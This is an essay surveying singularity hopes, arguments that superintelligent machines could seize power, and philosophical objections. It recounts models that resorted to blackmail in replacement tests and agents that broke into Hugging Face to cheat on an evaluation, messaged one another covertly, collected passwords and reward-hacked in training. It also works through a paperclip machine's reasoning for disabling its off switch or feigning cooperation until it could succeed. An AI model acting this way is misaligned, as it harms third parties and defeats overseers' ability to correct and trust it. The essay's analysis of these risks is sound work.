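Singularitarians expect a singularity and want to help bring about a good one. The word dates from 1991, and the movement took shape around 2000, when Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He had been working on the idea since his teens. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, reprints the opening of an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996. In it, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if computing speeds doubled every two years and computers then took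 over the research. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, then six months, then three months, and all the doublings together would take only four years. He calculated that the singularity would come in 2021 and added that he would like to bring it about sooner.

Goertzel remembers often hearing at the time that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to make such a machine friendly. Yudkowsky came to think the problem was far harder than he had supposed, and went from being one of the movement's enthusiasts to one of its best-known pessimists. Kurzweil remained optimistic, and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea of the singularity to a wide public. Singularity University opened at a NASA research centre in California in 2009.

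Fisher and Severini think the movement went out of fashion but its way of thinking survived among people who avoid the label. They distinguish a strong version of this thinking, in which a radical transformation is inevitable, from a weak one, in which it is likely if progress continues and superintelligence is feasible. Kurzweil holds the strong version, but the hopeful argument requires only the weak one.

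### The argument

Stripped of dates, the argument runs as follows:

1. What mainly holds us back in medicine, in science and in working together is a shortage of intelligence.
2. Machines can supply far more intelligence than people have, and cheaply.
3. The machines will apply it to our problems.
4. So people can overcome disease and scarcity, and perhaps death.

Altman expresses the first premise in *The Gentle Singularity*. He calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limits on human progress and expects both to be "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Once robots can build more robots and data centres, he argues, intelligence should cost little more than the electricity it uses. He writes that with enough of both "(and good governance)", people could in theory have anything else, though much depends on the governance.

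In Altman's account, the singularity is gentle because people get used to it. He predicts that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that each new wonder will soon become routine. He expected systems that find new insights in 2026, which the year's results in mathematics bear out, and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a more careful version of this hope in October 2024. His essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, takes its title from a Richard Brautigan poem in which people go back to nature while machines watch over them. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could exist as early as 2026, and asks what it would achieve in its first five to ten years. In biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years' worth of progress, enough to end most diseases.

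He bases this conclusion on how biology advances. Perhaps half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks more talent would produce many more such discoveries, for three reasons. The same few researchers keep making them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took some 25 years to see that it could edit genes. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large population of AI scientists could pursue many at once.

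These arguments are reasonable, but the evidence for each can be explained another way. The same people may keep succeeding partly because success brings them money and good students. A discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may have required a practical advance, such as cheap DNA sequencing, rather than genius. Amodei admits that his tenfold speed-up is a guess.

In July 2026 Sam Altman said that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what might come after superintelligence. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said this only days after an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied to talk of a singularity that the agent had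 been pursuing a task people gave it, and that OpenAI could still shut it down. Even so, the agent applied its intelligence to a problem in a way nobody wanted, which counts slightly against the third premise.

According to Klainerman, Amodei had by the autumn called for slowing the development of the most advanced models. He may still be hopeful, though. He opened his 2024 essay by saying that the risks are the only obstacle to a good future.

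### Wise managers

If a lack of intelligence holds back research, it presumably holds back government too. So the hope that machines will find cures easily becomes a hope that they will manage public affairs better than we do.

Kurzweil expected superhuman intelligences to seem like "transcendent servants" to people who stayed biological, and thought satisfying those people would take only a trivial part of the machines' powers. Moravec had a more detailed plan, in which robot companies would run the economy. Their makers would build all of corporate law into their motives, much as Asimov built his Three Laws into robots, so the companies would have no wish to cheat. If one went wrong anyway, the others would have instructions to cut it off or suppress it by force. People would keep the vote. Moravec saw little wrong with holding superior minds in bondage if their makers had designed them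 to enjoy it.

Goertzel's version of this hope is the AI Nanny. He argues for it in a long reply to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that a machine far cleverer than people might well destroy them. Goertzel agrees that superintelligence is possible, that it will probably come from machines that improve themselves, and that nobody can predict where it will go. But he denies that doom is the likely result. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Goertzel replies that this concerns only what is possible in principle, and that the laws of physics permit many things too unlikely to worry about. He argues that engineers will build a particular mind and teach it, and that it will grow up among people, so it won't be a random pick from all possible minds.

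Goertzel also complains that Bostrom considers the dangers of AI but neglects the dangers it might prevent. As technology advances, smaller groups with less training can do more damage, for instance with engineered germs. A machine guardian could watch for such threats. Goertzel concedes that this would be a kind of police state, but one with compassionate ethics and no material scarcity. He acknowledges the precedent of Williamson's humanoids, but answers that a machine designed to cooperate with people and take their reactions into account would be less likely to interpret its instructions so perversely.

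Goertzel points out that Bostrom moves from "possible" to "probable", but then does something similar. He thinks AI is not that likely to kill everyone and pretty likely to save us from terrorists, and he admits that both estimates rest on intuition. He makes a good case that doom is unproven. His case for putting an AI Nanny in charge is weaker, because the machine would have to be trustworthy from the day it took charge, and its right to rule would still need to be justified even if it were wise.

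Amodei takes his model of good government from fiction. *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes a passage near the end of his essay that calls the values of Banks's Culture a winning strategy, because they are the sum of countless small decisions with clear moral force. His example is *The Player of Games*, an odd choice because it is the novel about the blackmailed champion.

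### When intelligence is not what is missing

Amodei rejects the idea of a singularity in which AI equivalent to a country of geniuses transforms the world overnight. He argues that more intelligence helps little when something else is lacking, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells take days to grow, and trials in people can take years. Data are often poor, living things are complicated, and human institutions are slow. He therefore doubts that even superb machines could compress 100 years of progress in biology into one.

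He expects intelligence to find ways round some of these limits, for example by designing laboratory models that replace animal experiments. He also argues that clinical trials take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. This is the best reply to the objection, and it is a good one for medicine, where, as he says, people generally use a treatment once it exists.

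The first premise is much weaker for problems of cooperation than for medicine. A polio vaccine has existed since 1955, but seventy years later the virus was still paralysing children in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where war and mistrust kept vaccinators away. No new idea in biology would have helped much. Similarly, two countries quarrelling over a river may each understand the position perfectly and still want the water. Intelligence counts for something here too, since a very clever mediator might find a bargain that both had missed.

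The mathematical proofs that machines produced in 2026 are strong evidence that machines can supply intelligence, but we can learn little from them about how much a shortage of intelligence contributes to problems like cancer or war. Mathematics is unusual because a mathematician needs no cell cultures or volunteers, and a computer can check a proof in hours. A shortage of intelligence is therefore more likely to limit progress in mathematics than in other fields.

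### Who owns the machines

Moravec recognized the second difficulty. He reasoned that when robots do the work, money no longer flows back from industry to the rest of the population as wages. Owners would still collect dividends, but everyone else would have to live by selling services to them, as townspeople once served the gentry, with robots in the place of the serfs.

He expected voters to stop this. Governments could tax the robot industries and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. "We'll levy a tax on corporations," he said in an interview quoted by Elon University, and everyone would receive the proceeds for life. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert in the US government, to give all citizens shares in trusts that own the automated factories.

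Moravec's own examples make the plan look less secure. He admires Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for spreading their oil wealth among their citizens, while foreign labourers do the work that robots would do in his plan. Those labourers do not share in the wealth as citizens do, and Moravec notes that the threat to the arrangement comes from poor neighbouring countries. He suggests that poor countries could attract robot industries with lower taxes. But if the industries move to wherever taxes are lowest, the countries they leave can no longer pay the pensions.

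It is also unclear what would make owners accept the tax. Moravec recalls that factory workers won shorter hours only after difficult political struggles. Those workers could stop the factories by walking out, but the retired people he imagines would have nothing to withhold. He lists the vote among the very few advantages they would have left.

Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", but first he wants to make sure that AI systems reliably do what people collectively want. This order makes sense for safety, but whoever controls the machines at the end of the first stage will decide whether the second happens. Goertzel proposes developing AI in the open so that no small group owns it, although this would let bad actors copy it too. But in 2015 he already saw Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM moving into the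 field. He quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye on Bostrom's suggestion that governments might restrict the work to a chosen few. Tsegaye expected that people with guns and money would control those few, and that the machines would then destroy most of mankind on their behalf.

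## The fear that superior machines will seize power

Tsegaye feared the people who would own superior machines. Other writers think the machines would soon take control from everyone, including their owners.

### Warnings from 1951 to 2026

In the 1951 talk in which he mentioned Butler, Alan Turing gave a reason to expect this. He said that once people had found a method of machine thinking, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström traces the modern argument back at least to this talk.

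Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), worried more about the instructions people give machines. In a 1960 article in *Science* he wrote that a machine may act too fast for people to correct it, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can brake. He concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

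Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Kurzweil and Moravec and was frightened by the future they looked forward to. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, dealt with intelligent robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines. All of these might copy themselves, so a single mistake could spread without limit. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

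Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence*, where he compared humanity facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". He has since become more hopeful, according to New Humanist, because society now pays more attention to the risks. Yudkowsky has not become more hopeful, and in 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book concludes that life on Earth will end if the AI companies succeed in building machines smarter than humans at everything, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*

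Coxon issued his warning in September 2026 as he resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", which The Korea Times used as a headline (*Gambling with our lives*, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

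Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He gave this as a personal view in the post, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes, though the Korea Times' summary attributes the estimate to Anthropic. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

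Both men feared a superintelligence that AI systems might build by improving themselves. Hubinger said the models then in use posed a low risk. Coxon told CNN that the worst those models could do was probably to hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the messaging was marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*). Her suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well, because he had just given up his job, but his sincerity doesn't make him right. Hubinger's 10% estimate rests on an argument that anyone can examine without working at Anthropic.

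### Four premises

Most versions of the fear come down to these claims:

1. Machines will become far more capable than people.
2. Their goals need not be ours.
3. Most goals give a capable machine reasons to gain resources and to avoid being stopped.
4. If a much more capable machine did these things against our will, it would succeed.

If all four are true, building such a machine risks a takeover, even if nobody wants it to conquer anything. A "goal" here means the outcome that a machine's choices tend to bring about, so the argument does not require machines to have feelings or be conscious.

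The second premise relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and final goals can vary almost independently. The third is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Bostrom (2012) named and defended both in *The Superintelligent Will*, though the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued for something like the third premise in 2008.

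The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it runs a factory that can produce a million paperclips a year for ten years, and there is an even chance its owners will switch it off for good after the first year. If it carries on and accepts their decision, it can expect to make 5.5 million paperclips (half of one million plus half of ten million). If it instead gives up a year's production to make sure that nobody can ever switch it off, it will make 9 million, so it will choose to do that.

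The machine's calculation includes neither hatred of its owners nor a wish to live. If it ran a hospital and counted cured patients instead, the same numbers would lead it to the same decision. The same skill at planning can serve either goal, which illustrates orthogonality, and either goal gives the machine a reason to disable the off switch, which illustrates instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky explains the machine's indifference with the example of people building on an ant heap. Newport quotes him in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* as saying, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper".

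The example also depends on how likely the machine is to succeed in disabling the switch, and on what happens if it fails. If a failed attempt would get the machine shut down at once, before it had made anything, the attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above about 61%. A machine too weak to have that chance would cooperate, even with exactly the same goal. Its owners could then learn very little from its good behaviour about what it would do once it was stronger, so people who fear a takeover are not much comforted by machines that behave well today.

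Whether a machine has reason to resist being shut down also depends on the kind of goal it has. A machine that only has to make a thousand paperclips by tonight gains nothing from preventing a shutdown next year. Bostrom replies in his book that even a machine with a fixed target might never be certain of having reached it, and might keep acquiring resources to check its count. This is true only of a machine that tries to eliminate all doubt. So "most goals" in the third premise should read "most long-term, open-ended goals". Many things people want from machines, such as running a company profitably, are goals of that kind.

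### Will machines get that far ahead?

The first premise does not require an intelligence explosion. Machines that took fifty years to surpass us would also satisfy it, although an explosion would leave people less time to notice their mistakes.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport answered the September warnings by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks present systems are "nowhere near" humans' general capabilities. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects machines to need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively, and mentions multitasking as something people still do better. Mitchell and West both spoke to CBS News for *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

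Mitchell's "nowhere near" is still fair for physical work, but it is hard to defend for intellectual work after a year in which machines solved famous problems in mathematics. Multitasking seems a poor example, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Even if West's timetable is right, it only puts the danger further off and does not contradict the premise.

### Would a more intelligent machine be a better one?

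Many people object to the second premise by arguing that a really intelligent machine would see that it is wrong to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips. The tradition of Immanuel Kant supports them, since it holds, as Müller describes it, that a more rational being understands better what is moral and is better able to act on it. David Hume, by contrast, thought that reason cannot move anyone to act without a desire.

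Chalmers points out that if Hume was right, engineers can in principle give a machine whatever values they choose. They have less power over its values if Kant was right, but those values are likely to improve as the machine becomes more rational.

Häggström lists what would have to be true for morality to stop the paperclip machine. There must be moral facts that hold for everyone, machines included. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them. And learning them must compel the agent to act on them, so that it could not recognise that killing is wrong and kill anyway. Philosophers dispute each of these claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but admits that most of his own case would fail if they were.

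Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for us. If the moral truth is that there should be as much pleasure as possible, the machine might convert our matter into something that produces pleasure more efficiently than human brains do. Bostrom considers this possibility in his book and proposes a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure and we keep the Milky Way.

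Kant may still have been right, and Häggström's paper doesn't rule that out. But relying on his view for safety has a drawback, because people would find out whether it is true of superintelligent machines only by building one. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on accepting everything Hume said, either. Bostrom allows that some beliefs might motivate an agent without any desire. His thesis requires only that there could be a highly intelligent machine whose beliefs don't lead it to care about us.

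### One word, two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument that superintelligent AI threatens our existence to two claims: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both claims are true but reject the conclusion because they think it doesn't follow.

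Their complaint is that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning along the way. In the claim about control, it means general intelligence, the kind that people have, only much more of it. In the claim about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. An argument that switches between two meanings of a word proves nothing. (Rivers have banks and banks lend money, but nobody should ask a river for a loan.)

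Müller and Cannon try to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If a machine has general intelligence, they argue, it can think about whether its goals are worth having, as people can, so the orthogonality thesis is no longer believable without new arguments. If it has only instrumental intelligence, it may not be dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

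To become a threat, a Go program would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. But a program that can do this can presumably also question how much winning matters. An adult who plays chess with a small child may decide that enjoying the afternoon matters more than the result. Müller and Cannon list thoughts that people who fear a superhuman Go program assume it could have, such as robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and others that it supposedly could not have, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They find the line between the two lists arbitrary.

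Häggström replies that the machine could entertain every thought on both lists but would not necessarily accept them. When a paperclip machine wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard it should nearly always keep its current goal. He imagines an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine switches to protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, if it does. The paperclip machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

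Häggström is right that the line between judging means and judging final ends is not arbitrary. We can judge a means by the end it serves, but judging a final end requires some further standard. A burglar can rethink a whole plan after noticing that a police station has opened next door, without ever asking whether to be a burglar. The argument can therefore use "intelligence" in a single sense throughout, as skill at reaching ends in a very wide range of situations.

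His reply assumes a machine with one fixed final goal that it understands perfectly. People are not like that, and Häggström doubts that we have final goals at all. Today's AI systems learn from human writing and may be as unclear about their goals as we are about ours, so Müller and Cannon's question about what would happen if such systems reflected on their goals is still open. Their conclusion is also less reassuring than it sounds, because they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly, and they say that their argument may contain a mistake.

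*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same objection as Goertzel, that people treat a possible danger as a probable one. This is a fair criticism of the orthogonality thesis by itself, but defenders usually add a claim about training. Developers reward some of a model's behaviour rather than writing out its goals, and training strengthens whatever earned the reward, which may not be what the developers intended. Experience with real machines can confirm or refute this claim.

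### Intelligence and power

The fourth premise is that machines cleverer than people would end up in charge. But intelligence does not guarantee power. The cleverest people seldom run countries, and a physicist's intelligence is little protection against a hungry tiger. Amodei's point that intelligence achieves little when something else it needs is missing applies to conquest as well as to medicine. A machine that meant to take over would need electricity, equipment and time, and for now people control the first two.

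*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a group of experts who take roughly this view. They expect AI to do much of the work people now do, but not to overturn the existing order. They do not think it will produce weapons that let one side defeat all the others, and they expect people to remain part of the economy, if only as owners and customers.

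Defenders of the premise answer that the comparison should be between species. A tiger can kill a physicist, but tigers now survive largely where people let them. Humans gained this power by pooling knowledge, making tools and working together, and machines might do all of this better. A machine would not have to build its own factories if it could pay or deceive people who already had some. Amadori and colleagues also mention that machines could gain control through a gradual handover, without a revolt.

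People would have machines on their side too. In Moravec's plan, robot companies police one another, and a rogue machine would face opponents as capable as itself. This works only if the machines doing the policing do not share the rogue machine's fault, and they probably would share it if they were all copies of one model.

The premise is nearly true by definition for a machine that can outwit all of humanity combined, but doubtful for one slightly cleverer than its makers. Nobody knows where between these extremes the danger begins.

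### The charge of misguided panic

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper on the three doctrines, called in the magazine *Persuasion* for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. Another contributor to *Persuasion* replied that the "doomers" have mistaken a science fiction plot for a forecast. The writer accepts that AI can be dangerous and needs regulation, but regards the fear of a takeover as a misguided panic that drowns out sober discussion.

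The essay attacks three beliefs. One is that machines can improve themselves without limit, but the takeover argument does not depend on this as long as machines end up far enough ahead. Another is that intelligence can be measured and compared. The writer thinks it is more like beauty, a matter of judgement covering many different abilities, and notes that a machine may pass the bar exam without being fit to practise law. That is true, but the first premise does not require a single scale. A machine that was better than people at finding weaknesses in computers, at persuading and at planning would be a formidable opponent however intelligence was defined.

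The last target is the idea that machines will spontaneously develop their own goals and decide that humanity is a nuisance. Some people who fear a machine takeover do describe it this way, and so do films. But the paperclip machine keeps the goal that people gave it, and its owners become an obstacle to that goal.

The writer also suggests that the sentence becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help design a vaccine against all such viruses, or deal with an asteroid. These benefits are good reasons to want capable machines, but they aren't evidence about whether people could control them. A machine would save humanity only if it were under control, or at least well disposed.

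The essay makes a better point about how well machines understand instructions. When the writer asks a self-driving Tesla to go to the grocery store, it drives to the local Safeway because it knows what its owner usually means. Wiener worried that machines would carry out instructions too literally, and modern AI systems are much less likely to do so than he feared. But a machine can know what someone wants without acting on it, just as a swindler can.

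Some distinguished people share the fear. The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that an unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots would probably end in a loss of control within a few decades. He put the chance "way above 50%". New Humanist mentions a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert thought that superintelligence, if anyone achieved it, would have a 5% chance of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks such a catastrophe is less likely than an asteroid strike.

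These figures may differ more than the opinions behind them, because moderate disagreements about each premise compound into a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 50% chance, assuming that the ones before it are true, arrives at about 6% for the conclusion. At 80% each, the result is 41%, and at 95% each it is 81%. None of the estimates can be based on past cases, because no takeover has ever happened.

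### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, people have been able to compare the premises with the behaviour of real AI systems. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their safety tests on each other's public models (Anthropic 2025). In one well-known kind of test, a model working for an invented company reads that it is about to be replaced and that the manager responsible has an embarrassing secret. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail.

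This looks like instrumental convergence, but the scenario was built to make blackmail tempting, and the models may have recognised it as a test. They had also learned from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. A model could continue such a story without having any settled aim of its own.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence, because the company and the damage were real. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how it happened. OpenAI had given its agents 898 exercises in finding and using software flaws, including 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave one another messages, and 93% of the exercises they discussed were among those 198. When they got stuck, they looked for answers on other companies' computers.

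Newspapers called this "going rogue", as did Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Several experts objected. Newport argued in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that systems in this test are designed to hack into servers. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, saw inadequate systems for scoring the agents and detecting what they did, but no malicious intentions.

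Häggström, in *Going rogue*, accepts most of this but is not reassured. He points out that the agents were still pursuing the objective people had given them, as the paperclip machine does when it takes over the world. His argument is stronger than Newport's. Newport also overlooks that the agents were told to attack particular pieces of software, and that some noticed they had gone beyond this. In its written reasoning, one agent described an attack as "arguably unauthorized" and mentioned the goal immediately afterwards.

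Such notes bear on the dispute between Kant and Hume. Some agents recognised that the break-in was wrong or outside their instructions and took part anyway. One hesitated until another agent sent it the word "GO", which it treated as permission. Others read the same messages and refused, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." What a model writes while reasoning may not be the real cause of what it does, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Understanding that something was wrong did not reliably stop these agents, which counts against the hope that intelligent machines will therefore be moral. But the refusals count against the picture of a machine that can judge things only by its assigned goal. Müller and Cannon were right to think that such a system might question its task.

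The most telling evidence for the second premise comes from training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run the agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. In one case an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and got full credit. OpenAI wanted honest solutions but had partly trained its models to get high scores by other means. Defenders of the argument had predicted this gap between intended and rewarded behaviour.

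The third premise gets weaker support. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began to collect access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group, as Bostrom and Omohundro would have expected. But the agents were taking a hacking test, where the whole task is to gain access, so they may just have been doing more of what they had practised. They also calculated poorly, since most already had the answers they needed and kept going because they wrongly believed that OpenAI would check how they had found them. The intrusion did not improve their scores. OpenAI describes no plan that extended beyond the tests and no campaign to prevent people from switching the agents off.

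On the fourth premise, people should have stopped the agents sooner. OpenAI received an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Häggström notes that Anthropic knew of three such cases, the earliest in April.

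Even so, people stopped the agents once they understood what was happening. They also had better defences that were unused. OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards to see what the models could do, and during these tests it was not running the monitors that read a model's reasoning. It later estimated that those monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. In a follow-up test, a model was over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure when it had the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT.

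A hundredfold reduction matters a great deal for machines that people can still catch and shut down, but it would matter less for the machine in the fourth premise, which might need to succeed only once. The July agents also left their messages and reasoning where investigators could read them. A machine that had worked out that it should cooperate until it was likely enough to succeed, like the one in the paperclip factory, would leave much less evidence.

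## Philosophers who think machines cannot reach that point

The hopes and fears about superior machines depend on somebody being able to build them. Since the early 1960s, some philosophers have argued that nobody can, at least if the machine is a computer. Most agree that computers will do many things better than people. They all think some part of the human mind is beyond a computer's reach, but they disagree about which part. This disagreement matters a great deal for the fear of a takeover, because a machine that plans brilliantly might be a threat even if it feels nothing, while one that cannot plan is not much of a threat.

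### A truth that the machine cannot prove

The oldest of these arguments comes from mathematical logic. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) based it on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions with fixed rules for deriving formulas from them. For any such system that covers simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a formula that amounts to "This system cannot prove this formula". If the system proved the formula, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts the formula. So a system free of contradictions cannot prove the formula. That is what the formula states, so the formula is true.

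From this Lucas argued as follows:

1. A computer works by definite rules, so it can prove only what some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent and covers arithmetic, there is a true formula that it cannot prove.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.
4. So no computer can do everything a mind can do, and the mind is not a computer.

If an engineer added the missing formula to the machine's assumptions, the result would be a new machine with its own unprovable formula, which Lucas could also find. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name one machine and stick to it.

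The trouble is in the third premise. Gödel's reasoning shows that the formula is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that much about itself. To conclude that the formula is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people may be machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas answered that our contradictions are mistakes, which we give up when we notice them, whereas anything follows from an inconsistent system. He admitted that a contradiction might be so well hidden that nobody has noticed it yet, but thought that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. He may be right, but the third premise requires us to see that we are consistent, not just to assume it.

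People also seem to have similar blind spots. Lucas could not consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", though everyone else can see it is true. One of his first critics did not believe that a "logical conjuring-trick" could settle whether minds are machines (*Minds, Machines and Godel*, 1962).

Even if the Lucas-Penrose argument succeeded, it would offer little protection against machines taking control. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, it would show that no machine can have the same cognitive abilities as a human being. But a machine could lack one of our abilities and still far outperform us. Lucas himself wrote that machines may do better than minds in nearly all respects, and he called the question they cannot answer "niggling, even trivial". He also allowed that a very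 complicated machine might one day begin to have a mind of its own. He would then stop calling it a machine, so a superintelligence of this sort would not contradict him.

Chalmers made a related point in 2012, in a reply to Selmer Bringsjord, one of the commentators on his paper about the singularity. Bringsjord had argued that ordinary computers belong to a limited mathematical class and can never create anything beyond it. Chalmers replied that if human minds also belong to that class, it already includes everything from mice to Einstein, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near its upper limit of intelligence.

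### Skill, bodies and the first step

Hubert Dreyfus thought that computers would fail at everyday good sense, a much less exotic obstacle than Gödel's formula. His book *What Computers Can't Do* appeared in 1972, when most AI researchers wrote out knowledge as symbols and rules. In an essay he wrote with his brother Stuart, he described two schools of AI that had existed since the 1950s. One used logic to represent the world, and the other used statistics and tried to model the brain. Dreyfus mainly criticized the school that used logic.

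Learning to drive shows what he had in mind. A learner changes gear at the speed the instructor has named. After a few years the same driver listens to the engine, feels the hill and changes gear in the middle of a conversation, and could not state a rule for doing it. Dreyfus thought that most human intelligence was like this. His argument runs roughly:

1. Intelligent behaviour depends on a skilled sense of what matters in a situation.
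2. People have this sense because they have bodies and needs and grew up in a shared world, and nobody can write it out as facts and rules.
3. Computers have only the facts and rules that people write for them.
4. So computers will not behave intelligently outside narrow, artificial tasks.

He was right about the programs of his day, which could handle toy blocks on a table but did badly at almost everything else. But the third premise is no longer true. Training a modern neural network means adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve. Engineers do not write rules into it, and nobody can say exactly which rules the trained network follows, if any. In that respect it is more like the experienced driver than the learner.

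Chalmers had already seen that Dreyfus's argument does not rule out every kind of machine. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by manipulating symbols according to rules, but he allowed that it might be a mechanism of another kind, which engineers can also try to build. Chalmers similarly answers that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers can put the machine in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings.

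Forty years after his book, Dreyfus raised an objection to the singularity that he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit the "first-step fallacy" when they assume that continuing from an early success will eventually take them to the goal. Someone who has climbed a hill has no reason to expect to reach the sky by carrying on. A different kind of obstacle may lie ahead, and until somebody has ruled this out, success at a limited task is no evidence that the whole project will succeed.

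This objection is a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts a date by extending a curve, but it gives little reason to think that machines will stop at any particular point, because it does not identify the obstacle. It also becomes weaker as machines improve. When a program could only move blocks about, a sceptic could reasonably expect progress to stop. Machines have since gone on to chess, conversation and original mathematics, and anyone who still expects them to stop needs to describe what will stop them.

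### Minds and weather

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith do describe an obstacle, and they think it is permanent. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, hold that nobody will ever build a machine with the general abilities even of a crow. Slightly shortened, their argument is this:

1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as people is to copy the human brain and nervous system in software.
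2. To copy a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how it behaves.
3. For complex systems, such models are impossible.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So a machine as intelligent as people is impossible.

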